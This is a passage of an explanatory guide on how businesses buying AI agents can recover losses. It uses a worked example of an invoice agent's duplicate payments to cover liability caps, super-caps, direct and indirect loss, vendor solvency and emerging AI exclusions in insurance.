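The directive's rules on evidence are more useful to a business buyer, because its contract could adopt them for the buyer's own losses. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect existed or that it caused the damage, the claimant need only show that this is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The contract could also adopt the directive's rule that a manufacturer cannot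 escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale, if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control.

A buyer may also have to defend such a claim. A company that supplies an agent to consumers under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and one that substantially modifies an agent before supplying it may too. A manufacturer can't use its terms to limit its liability to an injured customer, and a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce that liability. It can seek the money from the vendor afterwards, unless it has waived that right. The directive allows such a waiver when the maker of a defective software component is a small enterprise, as many agent vendors are, so a company that plans to sell an agent under its own brand should check the contract for a waiver before signing.

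## How much can be recovered

Suppose the auditor traces the duplicate payments to the vendor's update, and the vendor accepts that it broke its promise. The company's net loss is $360,000. The contract may still entitle the company to much less, and the vendor may be unable to pay even that.

### How a cap works

The liability clause first excludes some losses altogether, usually "indirect or consequential loss" and often lost profits and lost data too. The general cap then applies to the remaining losses, unless a carve-out exempts them or a super-cap applies.

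Common Paper, a contract software company, finds that almost all SaaS contracts express the general cap as a multiple of fees paid. If the cap is "fees paid in the previous 12 months" and the faulty update arrives three months into the contract, the company has paid $60,000, so it can recover only $60,000. "Fees payable for 12 months" would raise the limit to $240,000. The cap usually applies to all claims combined, so a first failure may leave less to recover for a second. The buyer should also check whether the vendor's $60,000 advance for clean-up costs counts towards the cap. If it does, a $240,000 cap leaves only $180,000 for everything else.

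A super-cap is a higher liability cap for a named risk. *Risk, Reimagined* (Stanton, 2025), a law journal article that draws on interviews with a dozen commercial dealmakers, traces super-caps to a common deadlock. Sellers wouldn't accept unlimited liability for something like a data breach, which could cost more than the whole deal was worth, and buyers wouldn't accept a general cap meant for ordinary problems. The deadlock typically appeared late in the negotiation, when both sides wanted to sign, so their lawyers wrote a super-cap for that risk.

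Terms.Law, a lawyer's website, describes a structure in which the general liability cap stays at twelve months' fees. A super-cap, set at a multiple of that amount, typically covers intellectual property claims, data protection breaches and gross negligence. An agent's most likely errors, such as duplicate payments, fall outside those categories. They stay under the general cap, however high the super-cap is, unless the buyer gets agent errors added to the list by name.

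Carve-outs from the cap leave liability unlimited, and vendors resist them. The Terms.Law lawyer's usual compromise on gross negligence removes the cap only if a court finds gross negligence. That would rarely help here, because releasing a poorly tested update is careless but probably not grossly negligent. The same lawyer's list also includes "payment obligations", which normally means the customer's duty to pay the vendor's fees. A contract for software that pays bills should define the phrase, because it could also be read to cover the payments the software makes.

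A vendor's fees have little to do with what its agent can spend or delete. Lander & Rogers warn that a cap set at a multiple of the contract price may bear no relationship to the customer's exposure. If the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a year averaging $4,000, it pays out $40 million, and a cap of one year's fees is 0.6% of that. A buyer that bargains the fee down by half also halves its cap, while the agent can spend as much as before. The mismatch is worse for deletion, because the cost of losing a database like PocketOS's depends on who relies on it and how old the last copy is, and the price of a coding assistant reflects neither.

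PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing* reports that some vendors are trying prices based on work done, such as a charge per invoice. At $24 per invoice, the company would pay the same $240,000, and the cap would grow with the number of invoices. But a $10,000 invoice would raise the cap by the same amount as a $100 invoice.

### Which losses count as direct

The distinction between direct and indirect loss goes back to the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill had stopped because its crankshaft broke, and a carrier delivered the broken shaft late to the engineers who were to copy it. The miller couldn't recover his lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would stand idle without the shaft. The court distinguished between losses that arise naturally from a breach and losses that arise only because of special circumstances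 known to both sides.

English courts have traditionally read "indirect or consequential loss" to mean only losses from special circumstances, but in 2016 a judge gave similar words a wider meaning in *Star Polaris v HHIC-Phil*, a dispute over a ship. US courts draw a comparable line but often disagree about which side a particular loss falls on. A buyer would do better to list the losses it cares about and state that they count as direct.

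| Loss | Position if the contract has no list | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Probably direct, because paying bills is what the agent is for | Any sum the agent pays in error, less refunds received |
| Restoration | Usually direct if the cost is reasonable, though the vendor may dispute staff time | Overtime, outside accountants, rebuilding records and recovering money |
| Regulatory fines | Uncertain, and the law may forbid passing them on | Fines caused by the vendor's breach, as far as the law allows, and the cost of answering the regulator |
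| Lost business | Direct in some cases, but many contracts exclude it by name | An agreed sum for each day the buyer can't trade |

Contract wording cannot always make a fine recoverable. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal refused to let the supermarket chain Safeway recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed for the breach. Shelkey still advises the parties to agree on who bears regulatory penalties arising from the AI's use, because ambiguity benefits neither.

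The exclusion's exact wording matters too. Excluding "indirect loss, including lost profits" may still allow a claim for profits lost directly, while excluding "indirect loss and lost profits" probably doesn't. The buyer's list should therefore override the exclusion. In exchange, the buyer should expect to give up most claims for lost business, because a vendor can estimate the cost of correcting 300 ledger entries much better than the value of a contract the customer says it would have won.

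These arguments matter less when the loss is far above the cap. If the vendor persuaded a court to exclude the $60,000 of clean-up costs, the claim would fall from $360,000 to $300,000, but the company would still recover $240,000, the full amount of the cap. If the whole loss were under the cap, the same argument would cost the company $60,000.

### Setting the limit and the cap together

With a cap of one year's fees, the company bears $120,000 of its $360,000 loss even though the vendor is wholly at fault. A super-cap of three years' fees, $720,000, would cover the full loss.

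The sample schedule's limit of $150,000 a day would have cut the net loss to $90,000, if the clean-up costs fell with the number of duplicates. Even if the clean-up cost the full $60,000 because the accountant had to check every payment, the net loss would have been $135,000 ($75,000 that suppliers kept, plus the clean-up), which is under the ordinary cap.

The calculation is sensitive to how much the suppliers return. Here the clean-up always costs $60,000:

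| Daily limit | Share returned | Net loss | Buyer's share with a $240,000 cap | Buyer's share with a $720,000 super-cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | $360,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| None | 50% | $660,000 | $420,000 | $0 |
| None | 0% | $1,260,000 | $1,020,000 | $540,000 |
| $150,000 | 75% | $135,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $150,000 | 50% | $210,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $150,000 | 0% | $360,000 | $120,000 | $0 |

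At the 75% recovery rate, the ordinary cap covers wrong payments of up to $720,000, since the unrecovered quarter is $180,000 and the clean-up adds $60,000. Without a daily limit, the agent would pass $720,000 after about 29 hours, early on Sunday morning. With the limit, it would take until the fifth day. That is long enough to cover a normal weekend, but a company that closes for ten days over Christmas could lose $435,000 unless it sets the limit to zero before closing.

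The buyer should first set limits on the agent's authority, then work out the worst loss those limits allow before anyone would notice, and then ask for a liability cap of at least that amount, stated as a fixed sum. This order also makes negotiation easier, because a vendor that refuses to discuss unlimited liability may well discuss $435,000. Unlike a cap, a limit works regardless of who is at fault or whether the vendor can pay.

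A spending limit doesn't protect against deletion, so the buyer needs a separate estimate of the cost of rebuilding each system the agent can reach. If nobody can produce one, the buyer has good reason to withhold the permission.

### The caps companies agree to

Evidence on negotiated caps is thin, and much of it predates agents. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) compares vendors' forms, customers' forms and negotiated agreements. Nearly all vendors' forms (97%) limited liability, and 51% of those set the limit at 12 months' fees. Only 47% of customers' forms contained any cap, and over 70% of those set it at or above all fees paid. Fewer than 3% of customers' forms started from the vendors' usual cap of 12 months' fees.

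Almost 93% of the negotiated agreements included a liability cap. A buyer is therefore very unlikely to get unlimited liability for every type of claim, and can focus on negotiating the amount of the cap and its exceptions instead. In the first year, a cap of "all fees paid" is no better than a cap of 12 months' fees. It would match the $720,000 super-cap only after the company had paid fees for three years.

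AI vendors seem slightly more protective of themselves than other software firms. Stanford Law School cites TermScout data in which 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, against 81% of SaaS vendors in general, and 38% cap the customer's, against 44%. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Liability 101* notes that providers of hosted software may insist on unlimited liability from users whose uploaded data infringes someone's rights or breaks the law. A buyer that also answers for its agent's actions could owe the vendor far more than the vendor could owe it. If the vendor won't raise its own cap, the buyer can at least ask to have its liability capped too.

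Shelkey says sophisticated larger buyers are asking for liability tied to the outcome of the agent's work, and vendors are resisting. PYMNTS argues that a cap based on fees becomes harder to justify once a system can send millions of dollars to the wrong place. That may be true, but a vendor doesn't have to justify a cap that its customer has already agreed to.

The US government has also accepted a cap tied to price. Will reports that GSA's AI clause limits a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order. A percentage is defensible for that purpose because a bigger installation usually costs more to remove, but it would be a poor model for the agent's errors. On a $40,000 pilot the cap would be $10,000, and an agent with access to the live payment system could spend that on two or three invoices. The decommissioning cap doesn't limit or create liability for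 the duplicate payments. That liability depends on the rest of the contract.

### Whether the vendor has the money

A small vendor may be unable to pay even the capped amount. Suppose the faulty update reached all 100 of the vendor's customers and each lost a net $360,000. With three-year super-caps, the vendor would owe $36 million, but it collects only $24 million a year in fees. With ordinary caps, it would owe $24 million, a full year's revenue. If every customer had set the daily limit, the claims would total $13.5 million, which might still bankrupt the vendor.

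The vendor can't expect to recover much from its model provider. If it spends a tenth of its revenue, $2.4 million, on the model, and the provider limits its liability to a year's fees, as is usual, the vendor could recover at most $24,000 per customer. In this case it would probably recover nothing, because the model wasn't at fault.

Lander & Rogers point out that customers can often get better terms from smaller developers, which have less bargaining power, but that these developers are unlikely to be able to pass the obligations on to the large providers whose AI they use. As a result, a high super-cap is often easiest to get from the developers least able to honour it.

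Extra cover has a price. If each customer has a failure like this one once every ten years, paying up to the ordinary cap costs the vendor an average of $24,000 a year per customer, or 10% of the fee. The super-cap adds $120,000 per failure, or $12,000 a year. A vendor could fairly charge that amount plus something for the risk of many claims at once. A vendor that quotes $100,000 a year for the super-cap probably doesn't want to provide it.

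The buyer has cheaper ways to make the vendor's promise collectable. It can ask which company in the vendor's group is signing, look at that company's accounts, and ask a richer parent company to guarantee the debt. It can also pay monthly and reserve the right to deduct what the vendor owes from future fees. At $20,000 a month, it would recover the full $240,000 in a year if the vendor survived and the buyer still wanted the agent. A buyer that had paid for the year in advance would have to ask for its money back.

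### What insurers now exclude

If the vendor can't pay, its insurer might. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered losses involving it by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers paid for hacks they had never priced. They responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies.

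In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. ISO, part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard forms for US general liability insurance. Insurers had asked for the exclusions, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

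ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. The model in the invoice agent clearly meets this definition. But these forms change little for this buyer, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial loss, and paying 300 bills twice causes no injury or property damage. The forms would matter more for an agent that controls warehouse machinery, which could cause both.

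The relevant policy is the vendor's errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims that a firm's professional mistakes cost its clients money. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for E&O, directors' and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for the use or development of AI, among other things. An E&O policy with that exclusion would be nearly worthless to a firm whose only product is an AI agent.

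It is unclear how many policies now contain such terms. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading through general liability and E&O policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents policyholders, expects rapid adoption of some version, but thinks other insurers will charge more for the risk instead of excluding it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that many companies have already lost cover without buying any AI policy to replace it. She has a commercial interest in this coverage gap because she runs a firm that aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk.

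The exclusions are also likely to produce disputes. In the sample log, the model hadn't changed, and the fault was a prefix added by the ordinary software around it. The vendor would call this a common bug, and its insurer would reply that the loss arose out of an AI product. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

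### Cyber policies and cover for agents

The company might claim on its own cyber insurance. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), based on interviews with eight executives at major companies and with analysts, finds that insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. Most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorised access, but an agent can cause a loss through access it was deliberately given. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, says cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and no unauthorised use of credentials. The duplicate payments are such a case. A claim for a manipulated payment has a better chance because it at least involves an attacker.

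Some executives are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. If both became common, cyber policies would exclude most of what a buyer of agents fears. Insurers do have reason to be cautious, because they have little claims history to price from and, as Lyons notes, a single defect in a badly calibrated AI system can lead to thousands of identical claims.

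Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies specifically for AI, covering risks such as a model that performs worse than promised or produces false output. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for agents.

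If cover depends on audits or monitoring, the insurer may want to read the action log, test the agent or place its own software between the agent and the bank. The vendor's terms may forbid all three, so the buyer should get the vendor's permission before it signs the purchase contract or the insurance policy. The buyer should also keep in place the controls it describes in the insurance application, because an insurer may refuse a claim if, for example, the daily limit was never applied. The audit is useful even to a buyer that never claims, because the insurer chooses the auditor and loses money if the agent fails.

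Recovery also depends on how the policy counts errors. Suppose the deductible is $10,000 per event. If the 300 payments count as one event, the insurer pays the covered loss above $10,000, but if each payment is a separate event, every one is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. The policy should treat errors with the same cause as one event, much as the notice clause does.

A buyer relying on the vendor's insurance policy should ask for the policy wording as well as the certificate, because the certificate may not mention an AI exclusion. It should also ask about the total limit. A $5 million policy is large enough for one $360,000 claim, but if all 100 of the vendor's customers claim at once and share the limit equally, each gets $50,000.

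In England, the vendor's insurance can affect whether the cap is valid. When a court decides whether a cap in standard terms is reasonable, the Unfair Contract Terms Act requires it to consider the vendor's resources and how far it could have insured itself. In *St Albans v ICL*, a council set its local tax too low because faulty software had overcounted its population. The supplier, ICL, had capped its liability at £100,000 in its terms, although it had £50 million of insurance. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed, though it reduced the damages. An AI agent vendor that can't buy insurance will find a low cap easier to justify than ICL did. Because the court judges the cap by the circumstances at signing, the buyer should ask for the vendor's insurance policy then and keep a copy.
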